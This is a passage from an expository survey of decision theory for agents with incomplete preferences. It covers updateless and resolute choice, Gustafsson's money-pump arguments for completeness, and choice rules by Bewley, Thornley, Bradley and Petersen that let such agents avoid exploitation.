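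Let E be the expectation under the prior, U the utility, and π a policy, which assigns an action π(x) to every observation x. The agent finds the π that maximizes E[U | π] and, on observing x, performs π(x). McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, points out that the maximization does not use the observation. The agent can do it once, remember the result, and then just look up its actions. The hard part is estimating what would follow from each policy. That requires probabilities for facts about the agent's own computations, and Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" that supplies them.

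An agent that selects single actions can also get stuck with a bad policy that it expects itself to follow. In the wiki's example, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and asks for either $10 or $20. It gets nothing unless it would have asked for the same amount had the coin landed the other way. If its prior makes it confident that it would have asked for $10, $10 is the best single action. Comparing whole policies avoids this, because asking for $20 whichever way the coin lands is worth more than any other policy. With incomplete preferences, actions that are each acceptable can form a dominated policy even when no one is predicting the agent.

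### Cohesive decision theory

A similar theory appeared in academic philosophy at about the same time. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) starts from a case by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Accepting any given piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, since one piece cannot turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. So she accepts them all and ends up with −9.

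Arntzenius and his co-authors blame Eve's disaster on her inability to bind herself to stop, not on her decision theory. Meacham replies that an Eve who could bind herself would have more options and so would face a different problem, which does not excuse the result in this one. Some rules also avoid the disaster without binding. Meacham's own rule, cohesive decision theory, tells an agent to perform the act prescribed by the best "comprehensive strategy", which assigns an act to every possible decision problem. The value of a strategy is the sum, over possible worlds, of the agent's *initial* probability for each world given the strategy times the agent's *initial* utility for that world.

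Meacham stresses that his agent needs no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment, which he says distinguishes his theory from McClennen's. His theory therefore counts as updateless rather than resolute. Unlike Dai, he does not describe the agent as a computation. His theory has an evidential and a causal version. An agent who follows the evidential version pays Omega, because following the paying strategy is evidence that Omega predicted payment. An agent who follows the causal version pays only if the strategy counts as a cause of the prediction.

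He also asks which probabilities count as initial. Using the agent's first beliefs in life seems arbitrary, so he prefers the beliefs it ought to have if it had no evidence. A second version of his theory keeps initial probabilities but uses *current* utilities. The two versions differ when an agent's tastes change. Under the first, the potential addict tries the drug and then stops, as a resolute agent would. Under the second, the addict tries the drug, comes to prefer continuing, and continues, as a naive agent would. In such cases, an updateless agent behaves like a resolute one only if it chooses by its initial preferences as well as its initial beliefs.

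Meacham admits that his rules have awkward results. An alcoholic likes the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. The theory ranks strategies by how good it would be to follow them, regardless of how likely the agent is to do so. Resolute choice has the same weakness when an agent overestimates its resolve.

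### One idea or two?

Writers on incomplete preferences disagree about whether "updateless" and "resolute" mean the same thing. Sami Petersen treats updatelessness as an informal name for resoluteness. Elliott Thornley holds that the two ideas should be kept distinct because a resolute agent may update its beliefs.

Petersen's usage does little harm in trees that the agent knows from the start, as in most of the literature on money pumps. If both agents rank plans by the same beliefs and preferences, and there is a single best plan, they make the same choices. But Thornley is right that they reach them differently. After tails, a resolute agent can be certain that the coin landed tails, use this in all its other reasoning, and still pay because it planned to. An updateless agent also registers that the coin landed tails, since otherwise it would not know which part of its policy to apply,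 but it does not change its ranking of policies in response. This difference can also affect behaviour, as the surprise version of the counterfactual mugging shows.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to make updateless advice more palatable by presenting it as cooperation with one's past self. This framing brings updatelessness closer to resoluteness. In the surprise version, however, the past self had never heard of Omega and made no request, so the agent would be cooperating with what its past self would have wanted.

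### The independence axiom

Updateless decision theory grew partly out of doubts about the independence axiom. If an agent prefers A to B, the axiom requires it to prefer a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise to the same gamble with B in place of A, whatever C is. The usual rationale is that only one possible world is actual, so what would have happened in the others should not affect preferences in this one.

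Two months before he published his theory, Dai noticed that this rationale fails when an agent is uncertain about where it is rather than what the world is like. In his *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), someone clones you in your sleep, and you and the clone each wake up facing three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A, B gives vaccine B, and C gives A to the original and B to the clone. You want at least one of you to receive a vaccine that works, so you press C. But the value of receiving vaccine A depends on what the other one receives, so you cannot value the two outcomes separately and then average them. Nesov replied that the problem extends to every kind of uncertainty, and that agents should choose among whole strategies instead.

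Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, drew a stronger conclusion in 2022. He wrote that every argument for utility he knew of assumes that, after an observation, "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". Since updateless agents do not stop caring, he regards expected utility maximization as a mistake. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) quotes his comment and connects it to Hammond's theorem, which derives independence from separability and the requirement that agents carry out their plans. A trader can exploit an agent that violates independence only by getting it to abandon a plan halfway, so an agent that always carries out its plans is safe. Such an agent can violate independence if it gives up separability.

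Many people have a pattern of preferences described by the economist Maurice Allais. They prefer a 10% chance of €5 million to an 11% chance of €1 million, but prefer €1 million for certain to a gamble that might leave them with nothing. Suppose an agent with these preferences has a ticket that pays €1 million if an event with an 11% chance occurs.

1. For a small fee, a trader offers to replace it with a ticket that gives a 10/11 chance of €5 million if the event occurs. The overall chance of €5 million is then 10%, so the agent accepts.
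2. The event occurs. For another small fee, the trader offers €1 million for certain in exchange for the new ticket. The agent now prefers certainty, and accepts again.

The agent has paid two fees to end up with the prize its first ticket would have given it. A sophisticated agent foresees the second trade and declines the first, so it never gets the ticket it ranked higher. A resolute agent makes the first trade, then sticks to its plan and refuses the second. An updateless agent does the same, even if the second offer comes as a surprise, because it ranks the whole policy, including the 89% chance of getting nothing.

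This defends the agent's preferences against the charge that they make the agent exploitable, but gives no positive reason to have them. One commenter on the 2026 essay similarly complained that it shows only that one *can* give up separability, not that one *should*. Thornley added in the same discussion that Allais's pattern may not violate independence, since getting nothing after giving up a sure million may be a worse outcome than simply getting nothing. The essay answers that no behaviour could violate the axiom if one may redescribe outcomes so freely.

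An updateless agent doesn't have to violate independence either. Dai's own version chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, so its ranking of policies satisfies the axiom even when it pays Omega. He called the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty a temporary placeholder, and in 2026 he said the problem was still open as far as he knew.

### When several policies are maximal

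All these definitions require the agent to find the *best* policy, but an agent with incomplete preferences may have no best policy, only several maximal ones. The natural extension is to let the agent act on any maximal policy, but then it matters how the agent picks one and whether it sticks to it.

The example of A, A− and B has four policies if each policy includes what the agent would do at a choice point it does not reach.

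| First choice | Second choice, if reached | Outcome | Maximal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | A− | A | Yes |
| Keep A | B | A | Yes |
| Give up A | B | B | Yes |
| Give up A | A− | A− | No |

Suppose the agent picks a maximal policy afresh at each choice point. At the start it might pick the policy of giving up A for B, and so give up A. At the second point it might pick the policy in the top row, which is maximal because it leads to A. That policy prescribes A− at the second point, so the agent would take A−. Each of its actions belongs to a maximal policy, but together they make up the only dominated policy.

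Meacham's theory faces a similar difficulty with Satan's apple. One more piece would always be better, so no finite number is best. He therefore lets Eve follow any strategy that comes close enough to the upper limit. As he notes, this only permits her to stop at some point, whereas McClennen's theory requires her to stop if she has planned to.

An agent with a single best policy can work it out again at every choice point and always get the same answer, so it doesn't need to remember anything. An agent with several maximal policies needs some way to keep its choices consistent with one of them. It could pick one and remember it, as McAllister's version allows, but then it relies on an earlier pick much as a resolute agent does, and it has no earlier pick to remember when the problem comes as a surprise. Alternatively, it could always use the same tie-breaking rule, such as taking the first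 maximal policy on a fixed list. Dai's two copies coordinate in this way, since they have the same code and so break the tie the same way. Updateless decision theory does not settle where such a list should come from, or whether the preferences of an agent that follows one would still look incomplete from outside.

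## Can naive and sophisticated agents with incomplete preferences be led into a loss?

In the tree with A, A− and B, a naive agent can end up with A−, because after giving up A it plans afresh and isn't bound by its earlier aim of getting B. If it tosses a fair coin whenever it has to pick between two maximal outcomes, it ends up with A half the time, and with B and A− a quarter of the time each.

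A sophisticated agent can't use backward induction to predict what it will choose at the second point, because it will prefer neither A− nor B. If an agent with complete and stable preferences is indifferent between two later options, both compare in the same way with anything it could have now, so it can plan without knowing which one it will take. An agent with a preferential gap between A− and B does need to know, because A− is worse than A and B is not.

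### Forcing and non-forcing pumps

Ruth Chang described this tree, the Single-Souring Money Pump, in 1997, and Gustafsson classifies it as non-forcing. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with the exploiter at every step. It is non-forcing if every step is rationally permitted but at least one is not required.

Cyclic preferences allow a forcing pump even against a sophisticated agent. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and also prefers A− to B, where A− is A minus a payment. It starts with A, and a trader offers to exchange A for A−, then for B, then for C, stopping as soon as the agent accepts. The agent would accept the last offer because it prefers C to A. It would accept the second because it prefers B to C, which it would get by refusing. It accepts the first because it prefers A− to B, which it would get by refusing.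 Gustafsson calls this the Upfront Money Pump. The agent strictly prefers each of these choices given what it expects to do later, yet it pays for A, which it could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

In the Single-Souring pump, the agent has no preference for making either trade. A trader can't count on profiting, because the agent may stop at B, and the trader will then only have swapped B for A. As Thornley emphasizes in *There are no coherence theorems*, refusing either trade is enough to avoid A−.

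Gustafsson still counts taking both steps as irrational, so he has to explain which step was the mistake. His explanation leads to a decision tree that does force a loss.

### Precautionary backward induction

Gustafsson places the mistake at the first step. His argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* assumes that the agent knows the tree and has rational beliefs and preferences.

1. Giving up A and then taking A− is an irrational sequence of choices.
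2. So at least one of the two choices is irrational, since the agent's beliefs and preferences are not.
3. By separability, taking A− is not irrational, because the agent does not prefer B to A−.
4. So giving up A is irrational, at least for an agent that goes on to take A−.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent will in fact choose later. So giving up A is irrational even for an agent that goes on to take B.

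The last step assumes that the agent starts with the same beliefs and preferences whichever option it later takes. Gustafsson allows that the agent's *expectations* about its later choices can affect what is rational now, but he denies that the later choices themselves can. In 2016 he held the opposite view, that giving up A was irrational if the agent later took A− and rational if it later took B.

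He also appeals to regret. An agent that ends up with A− has reason to regret giving up A, but not passing up B, which it does not prefer to A−.

One could instead object to the second step using a kind of forward induction. The agent would assume that its earlier choice was rational, infer that giving up A made sense only as a way of getting B, and so take B. Gustafsson rejects this because A is no longer available by then, and he regards its loss as a sunk cost that should not influence the choice between A− and B.

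The five steps support a narrow rule for trees of this shape: do not give up an option for a choice between a souring of it and something you don't prefer to that souring. Gustafsson also proposes a general version, precautionary backward induction. Call an outcome of an option *allowed* if the agent could reach it by taking that option and then making no irrational choices. It is irrational to choose X over Y if

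- some allowed outcome of X is worse than some allowed outcome of Y, and
- no allowed outcome of Y is worse than any allowed outcome of X.

In the Single-Souring pump, the allowed outcomes of giving up A are A− and B. A− is worse than A, and B is not better than A, so the rule requires the agent to keep A. Gustafsson's direct argument for the general rule is that giving up A could lead to something worse than A but not to anything better. He considers this argument slightly less conclusive than the derivation of the narrow rule.

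The agent does not prefer B to A, so it gives up nothing it prefers by keeping A. Caution therefore solves the problem in this tree.

### The Dual-Souring pump

Caution doesn't help when every branch contains a possible loss. In the Dual-Souring Money Pump, which Hammond described in 1988, the agent first chooses between a branch that offers A− or B and a branch that offers A or B−, a souring of B. As before, A is (8, 3), A− is (7, 3) and B is (3, 8). B− is (3, 7).

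Precautionary backward induction does not rule out either branch, because each has an outcome that is worse than one on the other branch (A− is worse than A, and B− is worse than B). The agent may therefore take either branch and then either option on it. It may end up with A− when it could have had A on the other branch, or with B− when it could have had B.

The agent can still avoid a loss by taking the better version of whichever option it ends up with. So this pump, like the Single-Souring pump, is non-forcing, and a trader who uses it may again do no more than swap B for A. To get a forcing pump, Gustafsson uses the cautious rule itself to determine what the agent does.

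### The Precaution Money Pump

The Precaution Money Pump adds one more option, A−−, a souring of A− with a score of (6, 3). The agent still has a gap between A−− and B. It starts with A and faces up to four choices, all of which it knows about in advance.

| Choice point | Options |
|---|---|
| 1 | Take A− (7, 3), or continue to point 2 |
| 2 | Take A−− (6, 3), or continue to point 3 |
| 3 | Take B (3, 8), or continue to point 4 |
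| 4 | Take A (8, 3) or B− (3, 7) |

A sophisticated agent that follows the precautionary rule works backwards from point 4.

- **Point 4.** The agent has a gap between A and B−, so it may take either.
- **Point 3.** Continuing may lead to A or B−. B− is worse than B, and B is not worse than either of them. The rule therefore requires the agent to take B.
- **Point 2.** Continuing now leads to B. The agent has a gap between A−− and B, so it may take A−− or continue.
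- **Point 1.** Continuing may lead to A−− or B. A−− is worse than A−, and A− is not worse than either of them. The rule therefore requires the agent to take A−.

The agent takes A− at once, although it could have refused the first three offers and taken A at point 4. Every step the agent takes is now required, so the pump is forcing.

The loss need not be small. If A− were (5, 3) and A−− were (4, 3), the gap between A−− and B would remain, and the same reasoning would lead the agent to give up three points on the first standard. Gustafsson adds that if small differences in money don't change the preferences either, a trader can extend the scheme backwards so that the agent pays a large sum at the start to avoid a long series of such offers.

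The calculation depends on what the agent would do at points 3 and 4, which a cautious agent never reaches. Critics of backward induction object that an agent who has already chosen irrationally has no reason to trust itself to choose rationally later. Gustafsson therefore reaches the same result by assuming only that the agent stays rational, and expects to stay rational, at points it can reach without choosing irrationally.

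Suppose first that the agent can rationally reach all four points. At point 3, it then knows that it might take B− at point 4, so continuing from point 3 is irrational, which contradicts the supposition. Suppose next that it can rationally reach points 2 and 3 but not point 4. It would then take B at point 3, so at point 2 it might take A−− or continue, and caution makes continuing from point 1 irrational, which is again a contradiction. Suppose finally that it can rationally reach point 2 but not point 3. It would then take A−− at point 2, and since it prefers A−, continuing from point 1 is again irrational. The only remaining possibility is that the agent cannot rationally continue from point 1, so it takes A−.

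### A resolute agent in the same tree

The plans available at the start lead to A, A−, A−−, B or B−, and only those leading to A or B are maximal. If a resolute agent picks the plan that leads to A, it carries out that plan.

- At point 1 it refuses A− on its way to A, which it prefers.
- At point 2 it refuses A−− on its way to A, which it also prefers.
- At point 3 it refuses B on its way to A. It has a gap between the two.
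- At point 4 it takes A rather than B−. It has a gap here as well.

None of these steps goes against the agent's preferences. The same is true if the agent picks the plan that leads to B, since it has a preferential gap between B and each offer it refuses. The agent only has to make the same choice at point 4 that it made at the start, whereas a resolute potential addict has to stop taking the drug when they would rather continue.

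Gustafsson's agent would be no worse off if it did this, but it cannot rely on itself to do so. The naive agent is in a similar position, although the tree does not force it into a loss. It refuses A− and A−− because a plan leading to A is still available, but it may continue from point 3 intending to get A and then take B− instead.

| Agent | Single-Souring pump | Dual-Souring pump | Precaution pump |
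|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | A, B or A− | A, B, A− or B− | A, B or B− |
| Cautious sophisticated | A | A, B, A− or B− | A− |
| Resolute | A or B | A or B | A or B |

The Precaution pump therefore forces a loss only on the cautious agent. If rationality does not require that caution, it does not require taking A− either.

### The assumptions

Gustafsson uses the Precaution pump to argue that rationality requires complete preferences. He lists the assumptions of the argument.

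| Assumption | Content |
|---|---|
| Weak insensitivity to souring | A gap between two options survives some souring of at least one of them. |
| Symmetry of souring sensitivity | If a gap survives some souring of one option, it also survives some souring of the other. |
| Separability | What is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. |
| Backward induction | The agent takes account of what it would choose later, at points it can reach without an irrational choice. |
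| Irrationality of single sourings | It is irrational to give up X for a choice between X− and Y and then take X−. |
| Rational decomposition | If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then some choice in it is irrational. |
| Future-choice independence | Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later. |
| Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. |
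| Possibility | An agent could face the Precaution Money Pump. |
| Preferential invulnerability | If certain preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. |

Rational decomposition, future-choice independence and the irrationality of single sourings serve only to derive the narrow precautionary rule. Someone who accepts precautionary backward induction outright doesn't need them.

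The principle of preferential invulnerability extends the argument from one unusual decision tree to agents in general. Gustafsson defends it on the grounds that being rational should not be a matter of luck, so it doesn't matter that most people will never meet such a trader. The argument therefore does not aim to show that preferential gaps are likely to cause losses.

Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they depend on the argument for completeness. Thornley draws on this in *There are no coherence theorems* to conclude that if the argument for completeness fails, money pumps give little reason to expect advanced artificial agents to maximize expected utility.

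An agent might also object that A was not really available at point 1, since it could not make its later self take A. Gustafsson considers this objection for cyclic preferences and replies that he is criticizing the agent's preferences rather than its first choice, and that those preferences are why it can't secure A. This reply is less convincing for an agent with gaps. A cyclic agent would refuse A at its last choice because it prefers C, but the preferences of an agent with gaps don't stop it from taking A at point 4.

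### Symmetrical gaps

The Single-Souring pump needs a souring of only one option, but the Precaution pump needs sourings of both A and B. Symmetry of souring sensitivity guarantees that both sourings exist. Gustafsson reasons that a gap reflects some perplexity about how two options compare, and that if this perplexity can remain when one option is made slightly worse, it should also be able to remain when the other is.

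The principle can fail when options come in indivisible steps. Suppose scores are whole numbers that cannot fall below 0, and the agent has a gap between A = (8, 3) and D = (0, 4). The gap remains if A loses a point on the first standard. But D can lose points only on the second standard, and any such loss leaves it at (0, 3) or lower, which is worse than A.

Gustafsson's treatment of indivisible goods elsewhere in his book suggests a solution. Instead of lowering D's score for certain, a trader can replace D with a lottery that gives D with probability p and (0, 3) otherwise. The lottery's expected score on the second standard is 3 + p, which is still above A's, so the gap remains. The trader then collects a payment only some of the time but risks nothing.

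Another exception concerns people who cannot compare existing with never existing, since it is hard to see what a slightly worse version of never existing would be. Gustafsson sets such cases aside by restricting the principle to outcomes that an agent could bring about in some decision. Neither exception helps much when an agent cannot compare two careers, because either career could easily be slightly worse.

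### Rational decomposition

Wlodek Rabinowicz has proposed a counterexample to rational decomposition. He treats an agent with preferential gaps as undecided between several complete rankings. Suppose there are two, B ≻ A ≻ A− and A ≻ A− ≻ B. The agent may give up A for B, because the first ranking puts B above A, and then give up B for A−, because the second puts A− above B. Neither choice is irrational, but the sequence is, because both rankings put A above A−.

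Gustafsson objects that this agent considers each trade in isolation. Rabinowicz suggested avoiding this by supposing that the agent is wrongly confident that it will keep B. Gustafsson also argues that if a sequence is irrational but none of its choices is, the irrationality cannot guide the agent, because it never counts against what the agent is doing at the time. If one replies that it counts against taking A− at the end, then taking A− is an irrational choice, and the example is no longer a counterexample to decomposition.

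This reply is persuasive against the idea that a sequence of choices could be irrational even if no choice in it is, but it does not show which choice is irrational. An agent that regards its plan as a reason to take B at the second point can fully accept rational decomposition and hold that the mistake occurs at that point, and only separability rules out that answer.

### The precautionary rule

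Many people will find it odd that an agent should avoid a choice merely because it could choose badly, when the choice is entirely up to the agent. At point 3 of the Precaution pump, the agent can continue and take A, which is no worse than B.

The scores make the objection more precise. Suppose the agent expects to take B− at point 4 with probability q, and A otherwise. Continuing then has an expected score of 8 − 5q on the first standard and 3 + 4q on the second. For every q below 1, continuing scores higher than B on the first standard and lower on the second. So if the agent values lotteries by these expected scores, it has a gap between B and continuing unless it is certain to take B−.

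The same thing happens at point 1. If the agent expects refusing A− to lead to B with probability r and to A−− otherwise, refusing has expected scores of 6 − 3r on the first standard and 3 + 5r on the second. For every r above 0, refusing is worse than taking A− on the first standard and better on the second. The agent's preferences therefore don't require it to take B at point 3 or A− at point 1, and both requirements come from the precautionary rule.

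The rule is easier to accept for an agent that is indifferent between A and B. If such an agent runs even a small risk of getting B− instead of A, it does worse than it would by taking B, because the chance of A does not make up for the risk. If the agent instead has a gap between A and B, a small risk of B− does not settle how the gamble compares with B. Part of the rule's appeal may therefore come from treating gaps as indifference.

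Gustafsson discusses a related objection about an agent that knows its own tie-breaking rule. Suppose that in the Single-Souring pump, the agent is certain it would take B at the second point. It seems to have no need for caution, yet the rule still forbids it to give up A. He replies that his derivation assumes nothing about what the agent expects to choose, so its premises are just as plausible when the agent is certain. He suggests the case seems puzzling because people suppose it would be irrational for this agent to break its own tie-breaking rule. If that were true, taking A− would be irrational, and the derivation would fail. But that would also violate separability, since the agent's rule is not among the things it can still reach.

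The reply is correct about the derivation, but one can also take the case as evidence against a premise. An agent that gives up A with good reason to be certain of getting B chooses sensibly given its beliefs. If it then unexpectedly takes A−, its prediction was wrong. Under the irrationality of single sourings, the whole sequence is still irrational, because the principle requires only that the agent knew the tree. Someone who finds the first choice sensible could restrict the principle to agents that had no such expectation. The narrow rule would then not follow for agents that can predict how they will break ties.

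### Separability

The argument also works only if the agent is free to take B− at point 4 after turning down B at point 3. Separability guarantees this, because B is no longer available at that point.

In a discussion of the independence axiom, Johanna Thoma has criticized money-pump arguments for combining two standards of this kind. Backward induction is plausible if an agent should do as well as it can given the outcomes still available. Comparing the result with everything the agent could have had at the start is plausible if the agent should do well relative to the outcomes available then. Neither standard supports both practices. Gustafsson replies that an agent can accept both standards, and that they never conflict for an agent whose preferences satisfy expected utility theory. This shows that the combination is consistent, but it gives someone who accepts only one standard no reason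 to adopt the other.

In response to the pumps, Thornley proposes a policy that takes account of options the agent has already turned down. In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gustafsson objects that the agent has no reason to rule out A− at the second point of the Single-Souring pump, since no option still available is better than A−. He says his case for completeness has two parts, a money pump that relies on separability and a separate defence of separability.

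Without separability, the same cautious reasoning gives the opposite result. Suppose it would be irrational to take B− at point 4 after turning down B. Continuing from point 3 then leads only to A, so the agent may take B or continue. At point 2, refusing A−− therefore leads to A or B. A−− is worse than A, and neither A nor B is worse than A−−, so precaution requires the agent to refuse A−−. For the same reason, precaution requires the agent to refuse A− at point 1.

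## Which rules let an agent avoid these losses without overriding a preference?

An agent can avoid ending up with A− by following a rule for choosing between options that its preferences leave unranked. It doesn't need to choose a plan at the start and hold to it. Economists have long studied a rule that favours whatever the agent already has. Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen have each proposed a rule that also takes account of what the agent could have had earlier.

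### Keeping what one has

In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley added an inertia assumption to a theory of choice with incomplete preferences. Under this assumption, the agent keeps its status quo unless offered something it strictly prefers. In the Single-Souring pump the agent starts with A and does not prefer B to A, so it refuses the first trade and ends with A. It also ends with A in the Precaution pump, because it prefers none of the offers to A.

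Each trade gives the agent something it strictly prefers to what it had, so by transitivity it prefers its final holding to every earlier one. No series of offers can therefore leave it with a souring of something it has held, even if every offer comes as a surprise. The agent doesn't have to remember anything or look ahead.

Michael Mandler defended such behaviour in two papers. In 2004 he proposed that people hold on to what they have because their preferences are incomplete, not because their preferences change with their possessions. In 2005 he argued that the intransitive choices this can produce may be rational. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) cites his work for the distinction between psychological preferences, which are naturally taken to be incomplete, and revealed preferences, which are not. Suppose the agent keeps A− when offered B, keeps B when offered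 A, and gives up A− when offered A. An observer who infers a preference from every choice would conclude that the agent ranks A− at least as high as B, B at least as high as A, and A above A−, which is a cycle. But no trader can lead the agent around this cycle, because the only trade the agent makes is A− for A.

Status quo maintenance also produces a large gap between buying and selling prices. An agent that holds A = (8, 3) will trade it for an improved version of B = (3, 8) only if the improvement adds at least five points on the first standard. An agent that holds B will accept A only if A is improved by at least five points on the second standard. Behavioural economists call this pattern the endowment effect and often treat it as a mistake. *Choices without preferences* (2025) instead analyses it, along with status quo maintenance and the sunk cost effect, as a product of rational choice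 with incomplete preferences. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou 2012) uses incomplete preferences to explain status quo bias, putting off a choice, and favouring A over B more often once A− is on the menu. These models show that preferential gaps could produce the observed behaviour, but not that people behave this way to avoid losses. Complete preferences that depend on what a person owns could also produce some of the same behaviour.

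The inertia rule can make an agent miss a gain when a tree contains a sweetening. Suppose the agent starts with A and can trade it for B, then trade B for A+, which scores (9, 3). It does not prefer B to A, so it refuses the first trade and keeps A, although it could have had A+. The missed gain can be large, because the agent would still have no preference between B and the last option even if that option scored (20, 3).

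Looking ahead does not help if the agent expects to follow the same rule later. Once it holds B, it will refuse A+, because it does not prefer A+ to B. So it expects giving up A to lead only to B, and it keeps A. The agent could instead treat its current *plan* as the status quo. It would then leave A for the plan that leads through B to A+, and continue from B because it doesn't prefer B to A+. But an agent that keeps to its plan unless it prefers another one behaves much like a resolute agent.

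The rule also needs a status quo. If the agent holds nothing at the start of the Dual-Souring pump, the rule does not determine what the agent should do. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) therefore specifies a default act in its model of choice under inertia.

### Remembering what one has refused

Thornley's Caprice Rule applies to whole sequences of trades. The agent rules out any sequence if it strictly prefers another available one, and picks arbitrarily among the rest. In the Single-Souring pump, the agent therefore won't give up A and then take A−, but it may end with A or B.

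If the agent applied the rule afresh at the second choice point, only A− and B would be available, and A− would be allowed again. The rule therefore has to cover sequences that were available earlier. Thornley draws two policies from it:

- If the agent has turned down an option, it will not settle for anything it disprefers to that option.
- If the agent will be able to get an option later, it will not settle now for anything it disprefers to that option.

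The backward-looking policy makes the agent take B once it has given up A. The forward-looking policy makes the agent give up A in the tree with the sweetening, because it can still get A+. The agent may then take either A+ or B.

Thornley argues that the backward-looking policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X, and the policy now forbids Z because X ≻ Z. The policy would override a preference only if it permitted some option Y that the agent likes less than Z. But then X ≻ Z and Z ≻ Y, so X ≻ Y, and the policy would forbid Y as well. So the agent never prefers a forbidden option to a permitted one.

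This argument works only if at least one option remains permitted. To ensure this, the agent has to compare its future options with everything it has refused so far. Suppose it can keep A or go on, can then take B or go on, and finally has to choose between A− and B−. It goes on at the first point. If at the second point it considers only the option it is refusing now, it may go on again, since A− is not worse than B. But at the last point the policy forbids A− because the agent refused A, and B− because it refused B. An agent that remembers A at the second point foresees that both final options will be forbidden, so it takes B.

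The rule adds a restriction that the agent's preferences do not contain. Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, explains why preferences leave room for one. He distinguishes the choices that preferences permit, the choices they require and the choice the agent makes. When preferences permit several options, they can explain why the agent avoided the options they rule out, but not why it chose one permitted option over another. Something else, such as a norm or the way the options were presented, has to explain that choice. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, similarly concludes from a puzzle about two holidays that an agent can have incomplete preferences and be rational over time, and that the relation between preference and rational permission is subtler than people usually assume. Under Thornley's rule, for instance, the agent may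 not take A− after giving up A, even though it does not prefer B to A−.

### Strong maximality and Suzumura consistency

Petersen's rule builds on a choice rule that Richard Bradley designed for agents whose preferences may be intransitive as well as incomplete. Bradley argues that transitivity can force an agent to compare options it has no basis for comparing. His example is a teacher who knows her students' scores only as ranges.

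| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one student as better in a subject only if their ranges do not overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob, because Ann is better at maths and their English ranges overlap. She ranks Bob and Carol equally, because each is better at one subject. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so she leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require her to put Ann above Carol, but Bradley sees nothing irrational in her refusal.

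The teacher may not be indifferent between Bob and Carol. If Bob's maths range were one point higher, each would still be ahead in one subject, so her attitude looks more like a preferential gap. In that case her ranking would not violate transitivity. But the sweetening test assumes transitivity, so it cannot settle the question.

Bradley replaces transitivity with a weaker condition from the economist Kotaro Suzumura. Preferences are *Suzumura consistent* if no chain of weak preferences α₁ ≿ α₂ ≿ … ≿ αₙ occurs alongside a strict preference for its last option over its first, αₙ ≻ α₁. The teacher's ranking meets this condition. Preferences can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking if and only if they are Suzumura consistent, and any complete preferences that are Suzumura consistent are transitive.

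A teacher awarding a prize prefers Ann to Bob and regards Bob and Carol as equal, but does not rank Ann against Carol. The usual rule permits any maximal option, so she could pick either Ann or Carol, since she prefers nobody to either of them. Bradley thinks allowing Carol is a mistake, because Carol is no better than Bob, and Bob is worse than Ann. Under his rule, *strong maximality*, the agent first removes every option to which it strictly prefers another. It then removes any option it regards as equal to a removed one, and repeats this step until no more can be removed. The teacher removes Bob and then Carol, which leaves Ann. Bradley proves that, for a finite set of alternatives, this procedure always leaves something to choose if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent.

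He also proves that strong maximality and ordinary maximality permit the same options when preferences are transitive. The preferences over A, A− and B are transitive, so strong maximality alone does not stop the agent from taking A− after giving up A.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen adds a condition about the past. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent at a choice point may follow a plan if and only if

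- (a) the plan is strongly maximal among the plans still open, and
- (b) no other such plan was previously more choiceworthy.

Under condition (a), the agent never takes an option when it prefers another it can still get. Condition (b) only narrows the choice when several plans satisfy condition (a).

Whether the rule excludes A− depends on what "previously more choiceworthy" means. At the second choice point the agent can take A− or B, and it has never preferred B to A−. If condition (b) covered only the agent's past preferences between plans that are still open, it would permit A−. Petersen's results require the comparison to include plans that are no longer available. At the start, the plan leading to B was acceptable and the plan leading to A− was not, because the agent could still keep A. B was more choiceworthy in this sense, so the agent must now take it. Petersen's discussion of similar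 trees supports this reading. He explains that an agent may reliably pick one of two incomparable options because, when it chose its plan, something it preferred to the other option was also available.

There are still two possible versions of condition (b). The first excludes a plan if it was unacceptable earlier and another open plan was acceptable. The second excludes any plan that was unacceptable earlier, whatever else is open. If the agent has followed the rule so far, at least one open plan was acceptable from the start, and both versions exclude the same plans. They differ after a mistake. Suppose the agent gives up A by accident and can now get only A− or A−−. Both were unacceptable at the start, so the first version lets it take A−, the better of the two, while the second forbids both. This makes the first version more useful to an agent that can make mistakes. Thornley's backward-looking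 policy, read literally, has the same problem as the second version.

In the Dual-Souring pump, only the plans that lead to A or B are acceptable at the start. An agent that takes the branch with A− and B must then take B, and an agent that takes the other branch must take A. In the Precaution pump, the agent refuses A− and A−−. At the third choice point it may take B or continue. If it continues, it must take A rather than B− at the fourth.

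The journal version of this work, which Petersen lists as *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, assumes that preferences are incomplete but transitive. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, it characterizes the most permissive preference-based choice rule for such agents. With transitive preferences, condition (a) requires only that a plan be maximal, and condition (b) prevents the loss.

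### What the rule guarantees

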